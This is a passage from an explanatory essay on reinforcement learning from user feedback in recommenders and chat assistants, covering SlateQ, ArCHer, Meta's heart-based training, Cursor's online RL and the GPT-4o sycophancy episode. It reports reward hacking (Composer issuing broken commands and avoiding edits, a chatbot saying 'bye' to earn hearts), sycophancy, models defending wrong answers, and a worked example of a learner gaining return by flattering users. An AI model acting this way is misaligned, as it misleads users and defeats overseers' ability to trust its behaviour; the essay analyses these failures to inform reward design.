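The list of X and Y is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.2. The list of Y and Z is worth more, 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 7.6. Z is the least appealing video, but X would take more clicks away from Y. Finding the best list takes some computation, so the YouTube system ranked videos by appeal times value as a shortcut. Here that ranking would put Y (30) and X (12) above Z (8), so the system would miss the better list.

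The learner makes a temporal-difference (TD) update from each pair of consecutive visits in the logs:

Q̄(s, i) ← Q̄(s, i) + α·[r + γ·Σ P(j | s′, L′)·Q̄(s′, j) − Q̄(s, i)]

The reward r is the engagement with video i, and L′ is the list the user saw on the next visit. The sum averages over every video the user might pick from L′, which is less noisy than using only the one they picked. Since L′ came from the policy that produced the logs, this is a form of Sarsa, and it estimates that policy's value. The system then recommends videos using the new estimates, logs the results and trains again.

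Visits come at irregular intervals, so SlateQ discounts by elapsed time. Suppose γ is 0.9 per day. A user picks Y, which brings engagement of 4, and returns three days later to the list of Y and Z. The target is 4 + 0.9³ × 7.6 ≈ 9.5, so the estimate for Y falls slightly from 10.

### What viewing time leaves out

Ie and colleagues tested SlateQ for three weeks on a small share of YouTube's traffic, against a highly tuned system that maximised immediate engagement. SlateQ's users had more engagement time per session, and the difference was consistent and statistically significant. Both systems used the same network design and inputs, so SlateQ's longer horizon is the likely cause. But three weeks is too short to show how people's habits change over months.

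Ie and colleagues assume that engagement reflects "some form of user satisfaction", but people may watch videos they don't approve of. Someone who wants to fix a dripping tap might find the answer in the first video and leave after two minutes. If the first five videos are useless, the same person might watch for 25 minutes, and the recommender would receive a larger reward for worse recommendations.

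Viewing time is also never negative. A trainer can scold Kermitbot, but a viewer who finishes a video gives the same reward whether they hated it or loved it. Prolonging a session therefore never lowers the return, which is the condition that produced positive circuits in the maze.

A longer horizon partly fixes this. If people who waste 25 minutes are less likely to come back, the estimated value of the useless videos will fall. But people also return to things they wish they used less, and recommendations can change what people want to watch. Estimating future engagement more accurately doesn't solve either problem.

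### Recommenders in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests also support looking further ahead. *RecoMind* (2025) compared a policy that maximises reward over a whole session with one that looks one step ahead, in a test on 40 million users of a video platform. The whole-session policy led to 15.8% more watches of at least ten seconds. Watching for ten seconds is weak evidence of approval, but users also saved more videos, which is more deliberate.

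Effects on whether people return are much smaller. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that estimates the long-run value of each user-author pair. On the short-video feed, average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The paper equates a retention gain of this size with millions of additional active users, but 0.021% of even a billion people is 210,000.

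Pinterest has tried to avoid estimating cumulative reward. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) argues that signals of users returning are sparse, late and only partly due to any one recommendation. Its method searches past data for behaviour within a session that predicts whether people will come back, then rewards recommenders for producing that behaviour. This proxy replaces a value estimate and doesn't require TD updates. But keen users may both save more and come back more, in which case persuading others to save wouldn't bring them back. Pinterest's live tests partly address this concern, because retention-related measures improved as well as engagement.

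Another option is to wait for a fixed time and learn from the observed outcomes. An earlier Pinterest system, described in *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), predicted whether people would return to a saved image within a day or within seven days. In a two-month test with about 12 million users per group, clicks on revisited images rose by between 0.95% and 1.42%. Because the system didn't bootstrap, its training signal excluded anything that happened after the seventh day.

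### A question that pays off a turn later

Conversations are shorter than viewing histories, but they raise the same problem. Suppose a user asks an assistant to write an email to their landlord. The assistant can draft it immediately, or first ask what the user wants the landlord to do. The user's approval on each turn is as follows:

| Opening reply | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Return at γ = 0.9 |
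|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft at once | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.643 |
| Ask first | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.125 |

A myopic learner writes the draft because the draft receives 0.4 in immediate approval and the question receives 0. But the question leads to a conversation worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.25 from the second turn onward.

A TD learner learns this gradually. Suppose α = 0.5, all estimates start at 0, and the learner tries each opening once per round. After one round, the estimate is 0.2 for the draft and 0 for the question. The value of the turn after the question has risen to 0.4, so on the second round the question has a TD error of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, although the user still doesn't praise it. After the third round, the estimate for the question is higher, at 0.41 compared with 0.38 for the draft.

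### A critic over turns and a policy over tokens

The designer of a system that learns this way has to decide what counts as one step. A conversation with ten replies of 50 tokens each has 500 steps if each token is an action. A one-step TD learner would then need 500 passes to carry a final reward back to the first token, compared with ten passes if each reply is an action. But there are far too many possible replies for a policy to compare them all.

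Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, combined the two step sizes. Their method repeats four operations:

1. The language model holds conversations, and the software stores every turn with its reward and the response that followed.
2. A critic over whole replies moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ·V(s′), which is a TD update.
3. The current policy writes new replies to the stored conversations, and V(s) moves towards their average Q.
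4. The policy makes the tokens of a reply more or less likely according to the reply's advantage, Q − V.

The third operation lets the method reuse conversations from an older policy, because the current policy's replies determine V. All the tokens in a reply receive the same credit unless the designer adds a separate baseline over tokens.

In the guessing game Twenty Questions, ArCHer reached an average return of −17 with fewer than 1,000 games, while PPO needed more than 100,000. The paper's claim that ArCHer is about 100 times as sample-efficient is based on this comparison. Most of the experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the rewards came from games and a simulated shop. Zhou and colleagues left out tutoring and other dialogue tasks because these required costly user studies or had measures that didn't directly represent success. The experiments show that TD learning over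 turns can work with language, but they didn't test it on human approval.

### Judging whole conversations

Rewards for each turn may also be the wrong thing to collect. A rater comparing a draft with a clarifying question, and seeing only those two replies, can't tell which is better without knowing how the user will answer the question. For this reason, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues compare whole conversations in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024).

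The MTPO method looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. It doesn't convert the comparisons into a score for each conversation, because no set of scores can reproduce preferences in which conversation A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The learner holds two conversations from the same starting point, and a preference model estimates the probability that one beats the other, which is used as the final reward. A critic estimates this reward after each turn, using generalised advantage estimation, so the method makes TD updates when λ is below 1.

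In the test, one language model taught a topic to another. With a 3-billion-parameter model, training on whole conversations with an ordinary reward model beat training on single replies in 82% of comparisons, and the best version of MTPO beat single-reply training in 95%. With a smaller model, these figures fell to 55% and 72%. Google's Gemini Ultra, instead of people, provided the preferences for training and judged the comparisons, so the figures measure how well each method learned Gemini's preferences.

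Shani and colleagues gave the single-reply method better labels by continuing each conversation to its end before judging the reply. The two versions of MTPO still won 60% to 73% of comparisons with learners trained on these labels, according to a smaller judge. One explanation they offer is that the labels estimated the value of replies under the policy at the start of training, and these estimates became wrong as the policy changed.

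### Simulating the rest of the conversation

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) estimates the reward for each candidate reply afresh, without a critic. The software continues the conversation from that reply several times, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. It scores each conversation for task success and engagement, then subtracts a penalty for length. The reply's reward is the average score. To save computation, each simulation stops after a fixed number of further turns, w.

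This is a Monte Carlo estimate with a cut-off, and the method makes no TD updates. Unlike an n-step return, the score includes no estimate of what comes after it. In the landlord example, w = 0 would miss the benefit of the question, while w = 1 would include the good draft. A benefit that appears after the window closes does not affect the reward, although a bootstrapped estimate could eventually include it.

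The two methods also have different sources of error. A critic trained on real conversations can be inaccurate or out of date, but new data can correct it. A simulation always uses the current policy, but if the simulated user behaves unrealistically, more simulations only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

In one programming task, the user asked for code to split a text file into words. An ordinary model wrote code at once and made several wrong assumptions, while CollabLLM asked about those points first. A judge that looked only at the immediate reply scored the code higher, but asking first scored much higher when the evaluation included two or three simulated further turns. In a writing study with 201 people, CollabLLM also raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%.

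CollabLLM sometimes asked unnecessary questions. On a separate test of question answering, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, compared with 90% for the original model.

### Simulated users who are too easy

When a model plays the user, it determines what happens after each reply, and its feedback may also provide the reward. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who carried out 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent. The simulated users were more cooperative, gave complete information early and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake. They also rated the agent too highly, in GPT-5.1's case by 18% of the scale for overall ratings. Errors in both behavior and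 ratings tend to inflate estimates of return.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same assistant with different simulated users to compare the results. They used GRPO with a score for the whole conversation, without TD updates. When the simulated user was a model merely playing the role of a user, the assistant's score against that simulator rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people compared assistants in a writing task, they preferred this trained assistant to the untrained version only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance.

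An assistant trained with a simulator fitted to real users' writing did better, winning 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained version. Making this simulator larger improved the assistant further, but making the role-playing one larger didn't. A larger model may write more fluently without behaving more like a user.

These results are hard to reconcile with CollabLLM's, since CollabLLM also trained with a role-playing model and people preferred the resulting assistant. The two studies used different assistants and rewards, so the simulator may not explain the whole difference. Fitting a simulator to human data doesn't guarantee realism either. In the customer-service study, UserLM-8B, a simulator fitted this way, scored 62 out of 100 for resemblance to real users, below many general-purpose models. The best of those scored 76, and people compared with one another scored about 93.

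### Users who leave

A simulated user that always answers also makes clarifying questions look better than they are. In the landlord example, suppose some real users leave when they see a question and give no further approval, while everyone who receives a draft stays. Asking is then worth 1.125 times the proportion of users who answer, so it beats the draft only if at least 58% answer. Tests with this simulated user can't show whether enough real users would answer.

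*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which describes how to train simulators on real conversations, treats deciding when to stop as one of a simulated user's main tasks. It notes that people usually leave without giving explicit feedback. Leaving is therefore as ambiguous as a trainer's silence. If the software treats departure as the end of an episode with no reward, the TD error is −V(s). An assistant that solves the problem early may then receive a negative update because the critic had predicted more approval.

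Ignoring people who leave creates the opposite error. Suppose 60 of 100 users finish a conversation and rate it 0.9 on average, while the other 40 leave and would have rated it 0.2. The recorded ratings average 0.9, but the true average is 0.62. Counting the missing ratings as zeros gives 0.54, which is closer here but would be much further off if most of the 40 had left satisfied.

Bootstrapping has a version of this problem too, because an update from two consecutive visits needs a second visit. Suppose 90% of users return after one video and 50% after another, and each later visit is worth 10. If the software trains only on users who returned, both videos receive a future value of 10 before discounting. If it also includes users who left, with a future value of zero, the averages are 9 and 5. The software also can't tell at first who has left, because someone who hasn't returned after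 three days may come back on the fourth. The designer has to choose a deadline for counting users as gone, and a late one brings back some of the delay that bootstrapping was meant to avoid.

Studies that require a minimum number of turns can hide the effect of users leaving early. Wu and colleagues required at least eight turns with the assistant, and Suh and colleagues required at least five, so neither study could measure how many users would have given up after an unwanted question.

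### Learning from old logs

Logs record how people responded to an earlier system. Software can use them to evaluate a new policy by weighting each whole session by how much more likely the new policy is than the earlier system to make the same choices. This weight is the product of the ratios for each choice. If the new policy is twice as likely to make each of ten recorded choices, the session gets a weight of 1,024, and a few such sessions can dominate the estimate. A one-step TD update of an action's value avoids the long product, but it relies on the critic to estimate all approval after that step.

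*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) uses the first approach, without TD updates. Its recommender had the highest estimated session return of the methods compared, but it predicted users' next choices slightly less well than some simpler methods. The estimates depend on a model of how users would have responded, so they are weaker evidence than a live test.

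Relying on a critic can fail badly when the logs are fixed. In one ArCHer experiment, policies learned to play Twenty Questions from recorded games alone. A policy that imitated those games had an average return of −16.8. Maximising the critic's estimates while staying close to the recorded games improved the return to −14.1, but maximising them without that restriction lowered it to −20, the worst possible score. An unrestricted policy tends to find messages that the critic overvalues, and fixed logs contain no responses to those messages that could correct the critic. A live system can get those responses, but only by sending the overvalued messages to real people.

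## Training on the reactions of real users

A company with millions of users can collect people's real reactions instead of simulating them. Meta, OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor, have each described training a deployed product on such reactions. They describe scoring what the system has just done, but none of them describes a temporal-difference (TD) update or an estimate of the approval a user will give in later conversations.

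### Hearts for Meta's chatbot

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to leave a heart on it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta trained on these hearts, a method they call RLUF. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. If the share of replies that earned a heart on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-ups went with 5% higher odds. These correlations don't show that leaving hearts makes people return, since people who already like the chatbot may do both.

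Users leave a heart on only about 0.1% of replies. The software labels every other reply 0, whether the user hated it or liked it but didn't react. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million of these labels to predict the probability of a heart from the reply and up to ten earlier turns. The model scores a reply with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time.

The reward model was also good at comparing whole chatbots. Across ten earlier versions, the average predicted score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the live rate of hearts. But Meta had not trained any of those versions to earn hearts, so the correlation doesn't show how well the reward model judges a chatbot trained to score highly on it.

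Han and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with best-of-N sampling. The model writes four replies to a prompt, the software scores each one, and training makes the highest-scoring reply more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Because the method scores each reply separately, it estimates no return and makes no TD updates. Two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and only the weight on hearts varied.

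| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in live hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million live prompts. At the baseline rate, a million prompts yield about 1,000 hearts, so the aggressive version earned roughly 280 more per million. The moderate version's gain is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%.

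Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little, because the helpfulness model learned from comparisons and its scores have no natural zero. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.07 means that annotators would prefer the higher-scoring reply about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 means about 56%. The aggressive version therefore became only somewhat less helpful.

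### Why the chatbot said goodbye

Both versions trained on hearts became more cheerful, and both began to end conversations for no reason. In one example, the model replied to a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. The aggressive version sometimes answered gibberish with "bye" several times in a row and overused sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending love!" Both versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

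In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive a heart. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so they may be approving of everything that came before, but the reward model credits the last reply. A late key press in mountain car causes the same problem, though the delay there is a fraction of a second rather than several turns.

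Scoring each reply separately also ignores the future hearts lost when a conversation ends. Suppose a farewell has a 0.2% chance of getting a heart and any other reply has a 0.1% chance. A myopic learner would choose the farewell. If the user would otherwise have stayed for two more replies, continuing would bring an expected 0.003 hearts and the farewell only 0.002, so a learner that maximised undiscounted return would continue. But that learner would also have an incentive to prolong conversations that the user would be better off ending, much as Kermitbot had an incentive to keep circling.

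### Two gaps between score and quality

Over-optimisation is training that raises a reward model's score after the quality the score stands for has stopped improving. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that help show where over-optimisation can come from: the score used in training, the approval people would actually give, and the true quality of the answer.

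Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set widens the average gap between its score and people's approval. Suppose all the replies would please people equally, and the reward model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score will be about 0.10 too high on average with four replies, and about 0.21 too high with 32. Q-learning overestimates values for the same reason when it takes the maximum of several noisy estimates. Consistent errors do more harm. For example, models trained with PPO and GRPO gave longer and longer answers under a reward model that favoured length.

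At Meta this gap seems to have been small. The reward model's average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, and each figure lies within the 95% confidence interval for that version's actual rise in hearts. The reward model therefore still predicted hearts reasonably well after training had optimized for its score.

The more serious problem was that hearts didn't reliably reflect quality. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and that it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals because users seldom react warmly to them. A more accurate model of hearts would have the same two faults. They suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of adding the two together, but they hadn't tested this.

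A heart reaction also carries very little information. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, point out that the comments "redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" could both become a reward of 0.8. Their method trains the model on the comments without converting them to numbers or making TD updates. It could use comments from real users, but most users leave none.

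### Accepted and rejected code suggestions

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified example: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

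0.75·p − 0.25·(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A learner that maximises this reward will make a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. The designer can change this threshold by adjusting the reward values.

The update has the same form as COACH's, with this reward in place of the trainer's feedback. It uses no critic and makes no TD updates. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and the chance to show more suggestions elsewhere in the code, so it may reflect slightly more than the outcome of a single suggestion, though Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe no value function. The update requires data from the current policy, so Cursor must send each new version to users before it can make the next update. In September 2025 this took 1.5 to 2 hours.

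According to Cursor, the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes and users made the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, users who had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions and rejected 70 would now accept about 30 of every 79 and reject about 49.

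### Retraining every five hours

Cursor's Composer model carries out longer programming tasks, in which it reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar cycle. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

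Fast retraining largely avoids Deep COACH's problem with old feedback, because the reactions come from people using the current version or one very close to it. Most users respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Composer may take many steps before that response, so one reaction can cover a whole sequence of actions. The account doesn't describe a critic, bootstrapping, or any estimate of approval in later sessions.

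In an A/B test, which compares versions on randomly chosen groups of users, Cursor reports three changes for Composer 1.5:

- edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%;
- dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%;
- the delay before responses fell by 10.3%.

These are the company's own figures, published without sample sizes or margins of error. Whether an edit stays in the code is probably a better measure than whether the user accepted it, since the user has had time to change their mind. But people also keep faulty code that they haven't checked.

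Training also produced two cases of reward hacking. In one, Composer began to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. When it issued an invalid command to a tool, such as a broken request to read a file, the software discarded the example. Discarded examples can't reinforce anything directly, but they could still have this effect. Suppose a valid attempt at a hard task succeeds 20% of the time and earns +1 for success and −1 for failure. Its average reward is −0.6, so training makes valid attempts less likely. Action probabilities must sum to 1, so broken commands become more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping these examples and giving them a negative reward.

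In the other case, Composer asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the editing rate was falling and changed the reward function to stabilise it, but did not publish the new formula.

Both problems arose because Composer could avoid a negative reward by not making a proper attempt. Tab can also avoid one by staying silent, but its designers want it to do so when a suggestion is unlikely to help. Clarifying questions are harder to score. In the landlord example, a myopic learner asked too few because the benefit came a turn later, while Composer asked too many because its reward did not penalize leaving the work undone.

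### Whether users expose reward hacking

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues acknowledge that training on real users gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that hacking is also harder to get away with. They write that each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report", because people who are trying to get something done will object, whereas a simulation only records a higher score.

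The company's own examples give this claim little support. Users who saw a broken command may well have been annoyed, but the software discarded those examples, so the annoyance couldn't affect the reward. The company caught the excess questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code. The argument also holds only if the reward "truly captures what users want", and reward hacking happens when it doesn't.

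At Meta, however, users gave the aggressive version 28% more hearts, and staff found the needless farewells by reading its replies. If Meta had relied on the rate of hearts alone, it would have chosen the version with the most obvious reward hacking.

The claim is more plausible for failures that users can see and that cause them problems. A programmer often finds out within minutes that code doesn't run, and then deletes it or complains, whereas someone given a pleasant but false answer may never learn that it was false.

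### Thumbs and flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, noticeably more sycophantic. Sycophancy is a tendency to please people at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

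OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

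An example shows how adding a useful signal can do this. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the weights are w for thumbs and 1 − w for the main signal, the flattering reply scores higher overall once w exceeds 1/3. Below that, the honest reply still scores higher, so the new signal could look harmless in a test that gives it a small weight.

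The thumbs ratings were probably a contributing cause, but OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that separates their effect from that of the other changes, so they haven't been shown to be the main one. It is also unclear how new their use was. The first post describes thumbs ratings as an established part of shaping the model, while the second says that the update introduced them as an additional reward. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed not to have used the ratings this way before, because it had been collecting them for years. The two posts may refer to different uses of the same data.

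The second post describes training as rating the model's individual responses to a prompt and making the higher-rated ones more likely. OpenAI doesn't name the algorithm, so a critic may have estimated values within each response, but neither post describes estimating how satisfied a user would be after weeks of conversations.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the release, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy and went with the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. It recognised the problem within a few days of the release by monitoring usage and feedback. Real users can therefore help to expose a fault, but their approval in the A/B test had helped to get this model released.

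The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, adds that the version won its A/B tests because people came back more often. If so, a longer horizon alone would not have solved the problem. OpenAI's first post promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but if the company measured satisfaction by return visits, that change could have favoured the flattering model.

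OpenAI also said that it would test for sycophancy before each release and give more weight to hands-on testing. The main change was that concerns about behaviour could block a release even when A/B results were good, so approval alone would no longer be enough to justify one. OpenAI did not say in either post that it had stopped using thumbs ratings as a reward.

### When evaluators approve wrong answers

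Flattery raises approval without necessarily making people misjudge facts. Wen and colleagues examined whether training on approval also makes wrong answers harder to detect. They trained two 7-billion-parameter language models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. They used PPO, whose critic estimates the return only up to the end of the answer.

For the questions, the rewards came from models of human judgement. For programming, the researchers gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests, because their evaluators usually wrote only a couple of simple tests. People then judged answers the models gave before and after training, with 3 minutes for each question and 10 for each program.

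| | Questions, specialised reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved. With the specialised reward model, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed. Wen and colleagues report that the trained model defended wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence, and that the programming model wrote less readable code that passed the evaluators' tests.

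These results are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found what they describe as major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they corrected the bugs for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they do dispute whether these experiments show ordinary training producing that behaviour. The figures are therefore better read as an example of what can happen when a model exploits a poor reward than as an estimate of how much ordinary training leads models to mislead people.

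The evaluators also had only three minutes to check each answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens. They were already wrong on over 40% of the questions before the training began. People with more time, or with a stake in the result, might be harder to mislead.

### Thumbs-up ratings in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined over 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude chatbot had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Another language model flagged interactions that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values. In some of these, the chatbot emphatically agreed with users' stories of persecution, and in others it wrote complete personal messages that people seemed to send unchanged.

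Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Severe cases are rare, and even the most common type appears in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary conversations. But a reward based on thumbs ratings would favour the behaviour when it occurs.

The results changed when conversations contained signs of actual harm. Approval was well below average when people had acted on the chatbot's advice or adopted its value judgements in a way that conflicted with their own values, partly because they often expressed regret in these conversations. But approval was still above average when people had adopted false beliefs. Later feedback can therefore reveal mistakes only if people come to recognise them.

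The study doesn't establish that these behaviours caused the higher ratings. People chose whether to rate, each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody rated an alternative reply to the same message. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across different subjects, so the subject of the conversation probably doesn't explain it, but users who seek reassurance may rate more generously.

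The group of people who give ratings can also change. Flagged interactions became more common in the rated data during 2025. One possible reason is that better models make fewer basic mistakes, so fewer ratings are about such mistakes and a larger share are about personal conversations. A reward model trained on new ratings could then learn a different standard even if no user had changed theirs.

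Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness would favour such replies. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to provoke the behaviour, and had the reward model choose the best from increasingly large groups. The test scored single replies and involved no TD updates. Choosing from larger groups didn't substantially change the share of harmful replies. The reward model thus avoided the clear bias in users' ratings, but it didn't correct the behaviour. The model that classified the replies was inconsistent, which could have hidden a modest effect in either direction.

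## When the learner can influence the people who reward it

A system trained on immediate reactions, such as hearts and thumbs-ups, is rewarded for pleasing people as they are. A learner that counts their later reactions too can also increase its return by changing how they judge.

### A flattering answer that pays off later

Suppose a user scores every answer in a conversation with no fixed end. An honest answer earns 0.7. A flattering answer earns only 0.6, because she finds it slightly off, but it leaves her so well disposed that she gives 0.9 on every later turn, whatever the assistant writes. The returns are:

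- honest on every turn: 0.7/(1 − γ)
- flattering on the first turn: 0.6 + 0.9·γ/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both returns by 1 − γ shows that flattery has the higher return when 0.6 + 0.3γ is more than 0.7, that is, when γ is above 1/3. A myopic learner therefore stays honest, but at γ = 0.9, honesty returns 7 and flattery returns 8.7.

A TD learner can learn this within a few turns. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, and suppose the state description records whether the assistant has flattered the user. After many honest conversations, the learner's value estimate for an unflattered user is correct, at 7. It has no experience with flattered users, so its estimate for a flattered user is also 7.

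| Event | TD error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The learner flatters a user | 0.6 + 0.9 × 7 − 7 = −0.1 | Unflattered: 6.95 |
| She gives 0.9 on the next turn | 0.9 + 0.9 × 7 − 7 = 0.2 | Flattered: 7.1 |
| She gives 0.9 again | 0.9 + 0.9 × 7.1 − 7.1 = 0.19 | Flattered: 7.195 |
| The learner flatters another user | 0.6 + 0.9 × 7.195 − 6.95 ≈ 0.13 | Unflattered: 7.01 |

The first error is negative because flattery lowers immediate approval by 0.1. By the time the learner flatters a second user, the estimate for flattered users has risen enough to make the error positive, even though that user also gives only 0.6 in approval. An honest answer to her would have produced an error of only 0.005. An actor-critic would therefore make flattery more likely. If the estimate for flattered users reaches its true value of 9, the error for flattering a user whose value is 7 is +1.7.

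The update treats higher approval the same way whether the answers got better or the user became easier to please. In the standard theory, the user is part of the environment, and the learner is supposed to steer its environment towards states with high value. The same numbers could also describe good teaching. A tedious exercise might earn 0.6 and help the user get more out of every later turn. Banning all actions that lower approval now and raise it later would rule out the exercise as well as the flattery.

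### Learners that are only meant to be myopic

Setting γ to 0 removes the reason to flatter in this example. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines whether that is enough to keep a learner short-sighted. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in a learner's data that the learner itself causes. For instance, a recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can do better by improving its predictions or by making its users more predictable, either by changing their interests or by driving away those who are hard to predict. They call an incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training.

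They tested this with a two-action game based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating, like flattery, trades a small loss now for a larger gain later. It lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per step, while one that always defects gets −0.5. But defecting always gives a higher reward on the current step, so a learner with γ = 0 should always defect.

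A simple policy-gradient learner with γ = 0, which made no TD updates, almost always defected. Cooperation often appeared when the researchers kept the rewards and γ the same but added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that has recently cooperated may score well when selection happens, so the procedure can favour far-sighted behaviour even though every learner is myopic. Cooperation was most common with large populations and frequent selection.

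Q-learning with γ = 0, which doesn't bootstrap, sometimes failed without any such selection, mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. The learner couldn't see its previous move and usually repeated it. Repeated cooperation therefore brought rewards of about 0 and repeated defection about −0.5, and the two actions ended up with similar estimates. The result is fragile, because it needed a specially chosen starting point, and Q-learning always learned to defect from an ordinary one.

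The same confusion could affect the assistant. Suppose a myopic learner can't tell which users it has flattered and compares the average scores of honest and flattering answers. In a ten-turn conversation where every answer flatters, the average score is (0.6 + 9 × 0.9)/10 = 0.87, compared with 0.7 in an honest conversation. The learner would choose flattery without adding up future reward. A company that keeps whichever version wins a long A/B test also selects on delayed effects, even if it trained each version on single replies. OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update it later withdrew may have worked this way.

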